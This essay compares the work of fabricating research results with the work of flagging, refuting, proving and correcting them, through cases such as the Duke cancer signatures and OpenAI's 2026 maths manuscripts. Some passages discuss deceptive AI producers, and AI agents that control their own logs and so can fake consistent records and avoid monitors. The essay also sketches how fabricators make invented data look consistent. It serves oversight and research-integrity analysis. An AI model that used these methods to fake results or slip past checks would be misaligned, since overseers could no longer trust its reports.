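# The cost of fabricating a research result and the cost of refuting it

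## Inventing a result and refuting it: which costs are compared

Fabricating a research result means making up data or results and reporting them as real. A person can claim in a minute that a diet of bison and broccoli improves health, and can invent a table of patient data to support it in an afternoon. Testing whether such a diet benefits a general population would take years, as Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

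The size of that difference depends on which costs one counts. "Debunking" can mean several tasks with very different costs, and inventing a result does not cost the same as obtaining it honestly.

### The usual assumption about checking

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the filled grid in a minute by reading along its rows, columns and boxes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the more extreme case of two 1000-digit prime numbers multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The pair serves as a certificate, something delivered with an answer that lets anyone check it with little effort. A table of measurements in a research paper doesn't allow such a check, because the numbers look the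 same whether or not anyone measured anything.

Even when everyone is honest, checking work can take as much effort as doing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, as Wei notes, and fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

The assumption matters in AI safety because research on scalable oversight rests on it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes scalable oversight as reliable supervision or evaluation even where the task exceeds a human judge's capabilities, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as the problem of a weaker overseer supervising a stronger system. Jan Leike, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, said in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), that the common theme is that evaluating should be easier than generating.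 A person who judges an answer has an easier job than the system that produced it. If an AI assistant helps by pointing out flaws, its job is also easier than producing the answer, and judging its remarks is easier still. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, draws on the same idea.

Leike had already applied the principle to research in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He estimated that a paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). Yet review committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which he took as a sign that a little evaluation can capture a good deal about a large amount of work.

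The agreement rate is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. More importantly, the committees were judging whether a paper deserved a place at the conference. A reviewer with three hours mostly takes the reported measurements on trust, so the rate has little bearing on whether reviewers would notice invented ones. The 1,000 hours are also the time honest work takes, and a fabricator skips most of that work.

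*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* also includes exceptions to its principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Signing one's name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Leike added that inputs built to fool the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate.

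That last exception is the important one here because it concerns a deceptive producer, meaning a person or AI system that knows its result is unsupported and presents it as sound. A researcher who misreads a spreadsheet isn't a deceptive producer, and neither is a language model that garbles a number with no internal representation that the number is wrong. Both can mislead a reader, but neither chooses its output to get past a check.

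### Brandolini's law

The contrary expectation became an adage known as "Brandolini's law" or "the bullshit asymmetry principle". In January 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched a political talk show. The factor of ten is a figure of speech, not a measurement. Itamar, in *Brandolini's Law*, calls the adage a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and suggests a more widely applicable version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

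Refuting a claim can take far more or far less than ten times the effort of producing it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, checked a popular YouTube video of medical claims. By his account, the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to fact-check. If three days means 24 working hours, refuting it took 96 times as long as producing it. By contrast, mathematicians often need very little time to refute a claimed proof of a famous unsolved problem, even when its author has spent years on it.

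The anecdotes are also a biased sample. Most nonsense convinces nobody, so nobody bothers to refute it. The claims that get refuted are the ones that caught on, often because they suited what people already believed or because someone with money backed them, and they may be unusually hard to dislodge. An average over famous debunkings would therefore overstate the effort needed to refute a typical false claim.

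Also, Yates spent only part of his three days finding out whether the video was wrong. He checked each claim, telephoned experts, transcribed the interviews and wrote an article that people would want to read.

### Four tasks inside "debunking"

Suppose someone invents a sleep study. According to the paper, twenty volunteers took a new supplement and rated their sleep in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and their average rating was 3.27. Four things might happen to this paper, and they cost different amounts.

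*Flagging* is finding a reason to suspect the result. For example, twenty whole numbers add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05, and a reported average of 3.27 is impossible. A reader can check this in a minute with a pocket calculator. James Heathers and Nick Brown based the GRIM test, which checks psychology papers for anomalies, on this arithmetic. A flag doesn't prove fabrication, because a typing error or an unreported dropout could produce the same impossible average.

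*Refuting the claim* means showing that what the paper reports about the world is false, whatever caused the error. In this case, it means showing that the supplement does not improve sleep as reported. One way to do this is replication, repeating the study with new data to see whether the result recurs. Another is forensic reanalysis, working out from the published numbers, images or raw data what somebody must have done to produce them. Reanalysis often shows only that the evidence is worthless, which is weaker than a refutation because the supplement might still work. If the claimed effect is small, showing that it is absent can be close to impossible, even when it is quick to show that the evidence is bad.

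*Establishing fabrication* means showing, to the standard of a formal inquiry, that someone invented or altered the data. Refuting a result does not establish this, because a false result may be an honest mistake. An invented result may also happen to be true, if the fabricator guessed well, and then no replication will expose it. Even when a result is both refuted and shown to be fabricated, the two can happen years apart. In the Duke University cancer-signature case, outside statisticians showed that the published results did not hold up long before any official finding that a researcher had falsified data.

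*Correcting the record* means getting the result retracted and getting people to stop relying on it. An editor can complete only the first of these. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent paper that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. The journal retracted it, Wakefield lost his medical licence, and large studies found no such link, yet the claim still contributes to reluctance to vaccinate.

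The cost ratio for each task is *C* / *F*, where *C* is the cost of the task and *F* is the cost of fabricating the result. Brandolini's law, read literally, puts this ratio at 10 without specifying the task. For the sleep study, the ratio is plainly below 1 for flagging and almost certainly far above 1 for establishing fabrication, so someone could defend nearly any single figure for "debunking".

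The effort of fabricating a result and the effort of refuting it have to be measured in the same unit. A retraction may take 20 hours of an editor's attention spread over three years, and comparing those three years with a fabricator's afternoon would confuse waiting with work. Delay also does harm, because other people build on the result in the meantime, but it should be counted separately.

### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

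The resources needed to establish fabrication depend heavily on what an investigator has to prove. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services applies *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) to biomedical and behavioural research with Public Health Service funding. The rule defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. It defines falsification as manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the research record misrepresents the research.

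In practice, the same act can be both falsification and fabrication. The blog Science Integrity Digest gives the example of an immunoblot, an image in which dark bands show where an antibody has found its protein. A paper presents one blot for antibody A and an extremely similar one for antibody B. Clearly an experiment took place, and somebody passed off its image as the image of another experiment, which is falsification. It is also fabrication, because the experiment with one of the antibodies never happened.

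The difference between falsification and fabrication still affects how hard misconduct is to prove. Falsification often leaves an original that investigators can compare with the altered version. Sometimes both copies appear in the published paper, as with the two blots, and a careful reader can make most of the case from the paper alone. Fabricated data have no original. According to Science Integrity Digest, fabrication is harder to detect from a published paper alone, and cases often come to light through whistleblowers who work close to the person, though careful statistical analysis sometimes reveals them. An investigator then needs provenance, the record of which measurement, run or file a reported number came from, and that record is in the laboratory, where outsiders have no right to look. Sometimes this makes fabrication easy to prove, for example when a hospital never admitted the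 patients. More often the investigator has to show that the missing data never existed, and the suspect can reply that they existed and were lost.

A researcher who sorts one column of a spreadsheet and forgets to sort the next can publish a table as false as an invented one. Refuting the claim takes the same work in both cases, but establishing fabrication also requires ruling out the accident, because misconduct does not include honest error, as National Law Review summarises the rule. For a finding of misconduct, HHS requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community; conduct that was intentional, knowing or reckless; and proof by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. An investigator need not always prove a plan to deceive, because "reckless" extends to people who report results with indifference to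 a known risk of fabrication, as Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* explains.

The institution or HHS carries the burden of proof and must give due weight to credible evidence of honest error. Missing records help its case in two situations that HHS specifies: the accused researcher knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegations, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. A researcher who says the records were lost when a laptop died years earlier fits neither description. HHS lets institutions draw an adverse inference from other facts, but they would have to argue for it. A fabricator who keeps no records therefore saves effort and makes the fabrication harder to prove.

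### Faking, honest work and refuting

Brandolini's comparison leaves out a third kind of effort, doing the study properly. The hours below are invented for illustration and are for an average clinical trial that someone fabricated at a desk.

| Work | Hours (invented) | Multiple of the cost of faking |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the study honestly | 4,000 | 200 |
| Fabricating it | 20 | 1 |
| Flagging it | 2 | 0.1 |
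| Refuting the claim by reanalysis | 200 | 10 |
| Establishing fabrication | 1,200 | 60 |
| Correcting the record | 300 | 15 |

On these numbers Brandolini is exactly right, since refuting the claim takes ten times as many hours as inventing it. The usual assumption that checking a result takes less work than producing it also holds, because the refutation takes 5% of the hours the honest study would have taken. All four tasks together take 1,702 hours, which is 85 times as long as the fabrication but less than half as long as the honest study. The two maxims are compatible because "producing" a result means making it up in the first and obtaining it through research in the second.

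The right comparison depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to check a doubtful trial or rerun it should compare the effort of refuting a result with the effort of doing the study honestly. A journal that receives a stream of invented papers should compare the effort of refuting with the effort of faking. If refuting takes ten times as much work, one full-time fabricator can keep ten full-time refuters busy. Anyone overseeing an AI system that might deceive should make the same comparison as the journal, because a deceptive system can invent a result without doing the honest study.

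Leike offers a reason for hope, though he invited his audience to disagree with it. If detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, then a monitor that uses its full abilities should catch an agent of similar size. That condition concerns the cost ratio for flagging, and it has to hold even when the producer is trying to avoid the flag. The ratio in the table is 0.1 because the imaginary fabricator was careless. A more careful one would spend longer on the data, which would raise *F* but could raise the cost of flagging by much more.

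Refuting a result can also take more work than producing one honestly. Replication sets a rough upper limit, since a doubter can always run the study again with about as much work as the original would have taken. But ruling out a small effect may take a much larger sample than the original paper claimed to have. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike gives an example from software, where an AI system writes code that might contain a hidden trap and the overseer cannot safely run it before reviewing it. Leike thought that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

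## Formal arguments: when refuting costs more than inventing

A person can invent a factorisation as quickly as an average sleep rating, but a false factorisation is quick to refute. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 equals 81 × 99. Multiplying the two numbers gives 8,019, so the claim is false. (The real factors are 83 and 97.) The check takes under a minute and works equally well on mistakes and lies, because the checker doesn't need to know how the other person got the numbers.

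A formal proof gives the same protection. Its author writes it in a language strict enough for a program to check every step against fixed rules. The program rejects any proof with a false step, regardless of the author's reputation.

### Testimony about a past event

A reader can't confirm an experimental result from the report alone. Whether twenty volunteers really gave an average rating of 3.25 depends on what happened in the laboratory, and the main witness is the researcher suspected of inventing the result.

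Probability theory puts a limit on what a reader can learn from the report alone. Let *R* be some feature of the report. On seeing it, a reader should multiply the odds of fabrication by the likelihood ratio

P(*R* | fabricated) / P(*R* | honest).

The average of 3.27 in the invented sleep study is impossible. Only one in five two-decimal numbers can be the average of twenty whole-number ratings, so a fabricator who picks the decimals at random gets an impossible average 80% of the time. If typing errors and unreported dropouts put an impossible average into 5% of honest papers (a made-up rate), then finding one multiplies the odds of fabrication by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.

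A fabricator who knows the arithmetic writes 3.25 instead, and the ratio falls to about 1. If the fabricator draws every number from the distribution that readers would expect of an honest study, the ratio is 1 for the whole report, and no analysis of the report can change the odds. Few fabricators do this well, so forensic reanalysis catches some of them. Replication avoids this limit by producing new evidence about the supplement, but it can't show whether the original twenty volunteers existed.

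Experiments run entirely on a computer are an intermediate case. If the researcher releases the code, the data and the random seed, anyone can check the result by running the program again and comparing the output, but this can take as much computing as the original run.

### What checking found in OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, most of them the work of an unreleased AI model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. There is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. The release is useful here because only some of the results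 came with a certificate.

The certificates are proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's notes on the release, roughly 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A Lean file that compiles proves the formal proposition it contains, given the definitions and axioms it uses. For the other results, a person has to check the argument.

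OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals.

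At the end of November Infobae still counted three withdrawals, or 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the true error rate will remain largely unknown until people have read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean proof.

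Reading these manuscripts is slow. Infobae reported that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

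Lean checks the proof of a formal proposition, but a person still has to check that the proposition matches the claim in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manuscript from OpenAI's collection that requires a two-dimensional object, while the Lean version drops this requirement. OpenAI's documentation discloses the difference. A dishonest producer could exploit the same gap by proving an easy proposition and describing it as a hard one.

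Such mismatches are common even in careful work. AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean translations that people had written and reviewed for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, released in September 2026, doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different route.

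Even so, the certificate leaves much less to check. In one Lean project on Brownian motion, Qiu and colleagues note, the main theorem rests on 227 linked items, and a tool picks out 14 that a person should review for meaning. AI systems can do some of that reviewing. The best model that Qiu and colleagues tested judged 82.7% of 197 cases correctly, where answering "mismatch" every time would have scored 56%. (Another AI model supplied most of the reference answers, so the score partly measures agreement between models.)

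Producing a certificate need not take prohibitively long either. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, so the certificate added about a fifth to the time. Experimental scientists can't get such a certificate, because no program can check that a volunteer slept badly on a particular night.

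### Making a fake agree with other records

An experimental scientist can instead offer records that agree with one another. In an honest study, they agree without extra work because the same events produced them all. A fabricator has to make them agree, and the work grows with each record that a checker might consult.

In the simplest version of the invented sleep study, the fabricator needs only one number. An average rating of 3.25 works because twenty ratings can add up to 65. If the paper also reports that twelve women averaged 3.5 and eight men averaged 2.875, the two groups' ratings must total 42 and 23, which also add up to 65. The fabricator can work out these figures in a few minutes with a calculator.

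Now the journal asks for the raw rows. The fabricator needs twenty rows of whole numbers that reproduce every published average and look like real people's answers. Someone who slept badly on Monday will often sleep badly on Tuesday, and a few volunteers will skip a question. A table with ten columns has 45 pairs of columns, and a specialist may know roughly how strongly many of those pairs should be related. Typing such a table by hand is hard, but a short program that simulates twenty volunteers produces all 45 relationships at once. The journal's request therefore adds much less work for a fabricator who can program.

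Next, an investigator asks for the logs from the app where the volunteers entered their ratings. The entries need dates and plausible bedtimes, and they must match the rows. But the fabricator still controls the log file and can write it with the same program.

A fabricated result is harder to defend once the investigator checks records that other people hold. The supplier's records show how many capsules it sold to the laboratory, and the university finance office's records show whether it paid twenty volunteers. The fabricator can't edit these records, and so has to recruit an accomplice, forge a document that one telephone call would expose, or change the story to fit them.

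The chance of exposing a fake rises quickly with the number of outside records checked. Suppose each record has a probability *q* of contradicting the fake, independently of the others. The probability that none of *n* records contradicts it is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* = 0.3 and five records, this is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Checking all five might take the investigator a day. Assuming independence favours the investigator, though, because one excuse can cover several records at once ("we recruited through a private clinic that has since closed").

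The calculation also assumes that the investigator is allowed to see outside records. A supplier has no duty to answer a reader who finds a paper suspicious, so an official inquiry may be able to easily obtain a record that the reader can't.

If the producer controls every record, asking for more of them achieves almost nothing. One simulated study can generate the average, the rows and the logs together, and they will agree because they share a source, just as the records of a real study do. An AI research agent that runs its own experiments and writes its own logs has this control unless another system records the runs.

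Checkers can then either repeat the study or, if they arrange it before the work starts, rely on a record kept where the producer can't access it. For example, the instrument can send each reading directly to a third party. Posting a cryptographic fingerprint of the data file on a public site is a weaker safeguard. It shows that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was posted, but a fabricator can fingerprint an invented file too.

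### Temple's objection

Elliot Temple, who calls his philosophy Critical Fallibilism, rejects Brandolini's law. He argues that criticism is generally easier than creation, because one decisive error refutes an idea no matter how much work went into it. An unsigned glossary entry on the law summarises his reasoning. It says that a proposal consists of a goal, a solution and the reasoning that connects them, and that it fails if any one of these fails. Temple thinks people who believe in the asymmetry wrongly imagine that an argument collects points, say ten for each supporting reason, which a critic has to cancel one by one. On his account, a critic can answer a claim that has no support simply by asking for its source.

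He is right about a large class of cases. An average of 3.27 from twenty whole numbers can't be correct, and forty more tables in the paper wouldn't change that. A single wrong sign invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts. Explaining either error takes one sentence.

Finding the error can take much longer than explaining it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that one AI system drafted and another reviewed, after which a checker called OSVerify found a major error. The first system repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found no errors. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helps to test AI systems on research problems, told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that the team learned from the first round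 of testing how difficult checking can be. The models make mistakes that no human who understood the terminology would make, so reviewers can't rely on their sense of where to look.

In these mathematical cases, the decisive error was at least in the paper. When a fabricated result is internally consistent, the problem is that nobody took the measurements, and readers can't tell that from the text. Asking for the source doesn't help either, because the fabricator can supply a made-up data file.

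Temple could answer that a reader owes the paper nothing until somebody independent confirms it. This policy is reasonable and easy to apply for a reader deciding what to believe, but it treats honest papers the same way. A journal that rejected every experiment whose data might be invented would publish no experiments. The policy also doesn't help with the other tasks, since an editor can't retract a paper, and an institution can't find misconduct, just because the author hasn't proved innocence.

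The glossary entry concedes most of this, accepting that a clear counter-example isn't always available and that malicious lies about fabricated sources can take real research to refute. Temple's argument works well against careless nonsense, but the concession covers the case that matters when the producer is trying to deceive.

### Ma's argument about cost and volume

A community also has many results to check and limited time to check them. Jiaqi Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that science has depended on a filter that few people noticed. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many unreliable papers from appearing. AI systems have made plausible papers easy to produce without making them comparably easy to check.

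For fabricated results, this filter was the difficulty of sounding like a specialist, since fabricators always skipped the research itself. Someone who knew nothing about sleep medicine would once have struggled to write a convincing methods section, and AI removes that obstacle.

Ma adds that every verifier pays for checking anew. The author organises the argument once, but each reviewer and each later reader has to reconstruct it from the prose: what the central claims are, which evidence supports which claim, and what the author assumed without mentioning it. Filtering works only while the number of papers multiplied by the cost of checking one stays within the community's capacity. In symbols, with *N* papers, *c* hours per check and *K* hours available, it needs

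*N* × *c* ≤ *K*.

Suppose a field has 500 reviewers who each give 40 hours a year, so *K* is 20,000 hours. If a careful check takes 8 hours, the field can check 2,500 papers a year. If 6,000 arrive, reviewers must either leave 3,500 unchecked or spend only 3 hours and 20 minutes on each. Either can happen without anyone becoming lazier or less honest, which is why Ma calls this a problem of cost ratios and not merely of bad actors.

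OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts gave mathematicians this kind of work in a single day. If an expert needed 40 hours per manuscript, which is only a guess, reading them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

Ma doubts that better AI checkers will be enough. People who profit from plausible papers can keep using unreliable systems, however good the best ones become. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, each of which even a better checker still has to work through.

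Ma's pessimism seems too strong for mathematics, where errors can be found in the text itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which the company's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions survived revision. AI checkers, like generators, can also run in thousands of copies. Ma's pessimism is easier to defend for invented measurements, because even a better checker can't detect a consistent fake from a text that lacks the fact needed to expose it, though he doesn't stress this reason.

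His own remedy is the "blueprint", a structured map of the argument that authors would publish alongside the paper. It is based on a tool that Lean users have for splitting a long proof into small statements. Each claim, piece of evidence and assumption becomes a separate item, with links showing what supports what. In a blueprint of the sleep study, the claim that the supplement improves sleep would link to the average ratings and to the assumption that volunteers didn't know who had taken it. A reviewer could attach an objection to that assumption alone. Software warns about suspicious patterns, such as a claim that the author has marked as supported but not linked to any support.

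The author adds the extra structure once, and it saves every verifier time. If a blueprint takes *b* hours to write and saves each verifier *s* hours, it reduces total work when more than *b* / *s* people check the paper. With *b* = 10 and *s* = 2, at least six people would have to check it, and many papers never get that many careful readers.

Ma acknowledges that blueprints have limits. Lean can check mechanically whether a statement passes, but general research has no such test. An author can hide the hard part of an argument in one vague item. Nobody has yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time. An adversary can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose, though Ma expects some inconsistencies to become easier to spot.

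This last limit matters most when the producer is deceptive. A blueprint gives the fabricator more items to keep consistent, but the fabricator writes all of them. It would hinder fabrication more if each item of evidence had to point to a record that someone else holds.

### How many audits deter faking

An overseer who can't check everything may still deter cheating. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which one party can break a rule and the other decides when to inspect. Melvin Dresher analysed an early example in a 1962 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, where the inspector has fewer inspections than the other side has opportunities to cheat.

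A simple version for research results needs four quantities. A producer who fakes a result and isn't caught gains *G* compared with honest work. One who is caught loses that gain and incurs a penalty *F*. (*F* previously stood for the cost of fabrication.) The overseer audits each result with probability *p*, and an audit of a fake exposes it with probability *d*.

The chance of exposure is then *pd*, and the expected payoff from faking is

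(1 − *pd*) × *G* − *pd* × *F* = *G* − *pd*(*G* + *F*).

Honest work has a payoff of zero on this scale. Faking therefore stops being worthwhile once *G* − *pd*(*G* + *F*) is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

If the gain is 1, the penalty is 9 and the detection probability is 0.5, the required audit rate is 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, or one result in five. If a full audit takes 800 hours, the overseer spends an average of 160 hours per submitted result, honest or fabricated. In the previous section's invented clinical trial, fabrication took 20 hours and honest work took 4,000. Deterrence would take eight times as many hours as faking one result but only 4% as many as doing the study, which a funder might well accept.

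The result depends heavily on *d* and *F*:

| Gain *G* | Penalty *F* | Detection *d* | Required audit rate *p* | Audit hours per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 160 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 800 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.05 | 2 (impossible) | none suffices |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 800 |

With these gains and penalties, an audit that exposes fewer than one fake in ten can't deter anyone, even if the overseer audits everything. A producer who writes all the records can push *d* towards zero. A low penalty also weakens deterrence. A paper mill that submits under invented names loses little when an editor catches one paper, so its *F* is close to zero.

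Audits that wrongly convict honest researchers also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less attractive. If an audit convicts an honest researcher with probability *e*, at the same penalty, the condition becomes *p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*) − *eF*). With *e* = 0.05, the required rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.22. That increase is small, but the researchers who are wrongly convicted lose their careers.

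The overseer also has to keep auditing after audits have reduced faking. Suppose an undetected fake wastes 16,000 hours of other people's research, and exposing it saves all of those hours. An audit has a 0.5 chance of exposing a fake, so it saves 8,000 hours on average if the result is fake and nothing if it is honest. An audit takes 800 hours, so on average it saves more time than it takes only when more than 10% of results are fake. An overseer who decides case by case will stop auditing once the share falls below 10%, and then producers will gain from faking again. In equilibrium, the overseer audits 20% of results and producers fake 10% of them.

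To reduce the share to zero, the overseer must commit in advance to audits that will look like a waste of money. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir discuss this advantage of announcing a binding audit rate under the name "inspector leadership" in their handbook chapter *Inspection Games* (2002). The model assumes that the producer knows the audit rate and weighs the consequences, but someone who fakes a result in a panic before a deadline may do neither.

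### When the assumption is inverted

Checking a result takes more work than faking it when two conditions both hold. The fact that would settle whether the result is real must lie outside the material the producer delivered, and the producer must be able to make that material consistent easily. A false proof submitted in Lean fails the first condition, provided someone reads the formal proposition. A trial that claims patients from a named hospital may meet the first condition but fail the second, if the hospital responds to inquiries.

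Refuting a result can take more work than inventing it even when there is only one to check, but when there are many, nobody does the laborious checks. Deterrence can reduce the number of checks needed only if an audit has a fair chance of exposing a fake and the producer has something to lose.

Refuting a result costs more than obtaining it honestly only in rarer cases. One is a replication that needs a much larger sample than the original study. Another is a result that rests on an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate.

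## Case reports: how particular frauds were exposed

Investigators often expose a fabricated result by finding a detail the fabricator overlooked, such as an older dataset with the same numbers or the time when someone opened a survey. Finding it has taken from a few days to several years. Case records give dates for most steps but seldom the hours of work involved, and they almost never show how long the fabrication took. Any comparison of the work needed to fabricate a result and to refute it is therefore partly a guess, even in closely studied cases.

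### The Duke cancer signatures

In late 2006 Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, cancer researchers at Duke University, published a method for choosing chemotherapy in *Nature Medicine* with several colleagues. They started from a standard panel of 60 human cancer cell lines whose responses to each drug were public. For a given drug, the team picked the most sensitive and the most resistant cell lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between them, and built a model from those genes. The model was meant to predict whether the drug would work for a patient from the activity of the same genes in the patient's tumour. In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) reported that 212 papers had cited the method by August 2009.

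Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, who analyse biological data at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, examined the paper because their colleagues wanted to use it. According to the timeline in Baggerly (2012), *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, they sent Potti and Nevins their first questions on 8 November 2006 and a report describing errors 13 days later, on 21 November.

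One early discovery was that many genes in the published lists were off by one row. Where the MD Anderson analysis picked the gene probe numbered 31322, the Duke list had 31321. A spreadsheet slip could explain that, but correcting it still left 19 of the 50 genes for one drug, docetaxel, that didn't belong on the list. Coombes (2012), in *The need for publicly verifiable and reproducible data and analyses*, traced 14 of them to a gene list in another team's paper, which had supplied the test data. It is hard to see how a shifted column could have added the other five, which were the genes the Duke team had named when explaining why its results made biological sense.

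The doxorubicin result was harder to check. The Duke team had tested its prediction on samples from 122 leukaemia patients and counted 23 as sensitive to the drug and 99 as resistant. The study that supplied the samples had counted 94 as sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 as resistant. The near-reversal suggested that somebody had swapped the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels, in which case the model would recommend doxorubicin to the patients it was least likely to help.

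To check this, Baggerly and Coombes had to identify the data in a file that Duke had posted without names on its rows or sample columns. They worked out by experiment that somebody had taken logarithms of the public measurements, rescaled each gene, undone the logarithms and rounded to two decimals. They put the public data through the same steps and compared rows by brute force until all 8,958 matched. They could then identify the cell lines, and found that the labels were indeed reversed. They also found that only 84 of the 122 patient samples were distinct. One appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

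Coombes estimated that they spent more than 1,500 hours in total, about nine months of full-time work for one person. They spent nearly all of that time refuting the claims in several papers by forensic reanalysis. If the falsification took 100 hours, refuting it took at least 15 times as long, and if it took 10 hours, at least 150 times as long. Both falsification times are guesses.

The total was large partly because the Duke team kept replying. It posted new data and code in early 2007, and some of the numbers changed. When *Nature Medicine* printed the MD Anderson criticism that November, Potti and Nevins answered in the same issue that the labels were accurate and they had made the approach work again. They and their collaborators also published signatures for more drugs. Baggerly and Coombes had another set of files to reconstruct after each reply or new paper.

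In June 2009 Baggerly and Coombes learned that Duke had been running clinical trials based on the signatures since 2007. They wrote up their evidence for a statistics journal, which accepted it within two weeks, and Duke suspended the trials and began an investigation. During the investigation, the Duke team posted data on 59 ovarian cancer samples it had used to validate its predictions. Baggerly and Coombes found that all 59 were mislabeled, 43 with the wrong sample labels and 16 with the wrong gene labels. Duke nevertheless restarted the trials on 29 January 2010, announcing that the investigation had strengthened its confidence in the approach. When Baggerly and Coombes asked to see the review, Duke told them it was confidential.

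Coombes thinks the investigators either missed the errors or didn't understand how serious they were, and he points to his own 1,500 hours to explain why. He also blames the procedures. Universities know how to investigate misconduct, but they do it too slowly to protect patients in a running trial, and they don't know what to do when someone tells them the science is wrong. His complaint was that the analysis didn't support the treatment, and it would have been just as urgent if every error had been honest.

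On 16 July 2010, the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Within four days, critics had written to Harold Varmus, the director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), and Duke had suspended the trials again. Duke ended them on 9 November, and Potti resigned ten days later. The scholarship had nothing to do with gene signatures, but a journalist could check the claim with very little effort because an outside body kept the list of scholars.

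The scandal over the false scholarship may get slightly too much credit for stopping the trials. NCI was partly funding one of them, so it could insist on data and code that Baggerly and Coombes could only request. It had demanded both in April 2010 and found problems in May, and on 29 June it told the Duke team to search for data that could justify the trials. NCI might well have stopped the trials without the scandal.

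In November 2015, nine years after the first questions, the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) published findings of misconduct in the Federal Register. ORI found that Potti had reported in a grant application that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only four patients had enrolled and none had responded. It also found that he had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 subjects in a manuscript. Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings. Checking enrolment records is enough to show that patients never enrolled, so this proof may have required much less work than the reanalysis, but Baggerly and Coombes had no access to those records.

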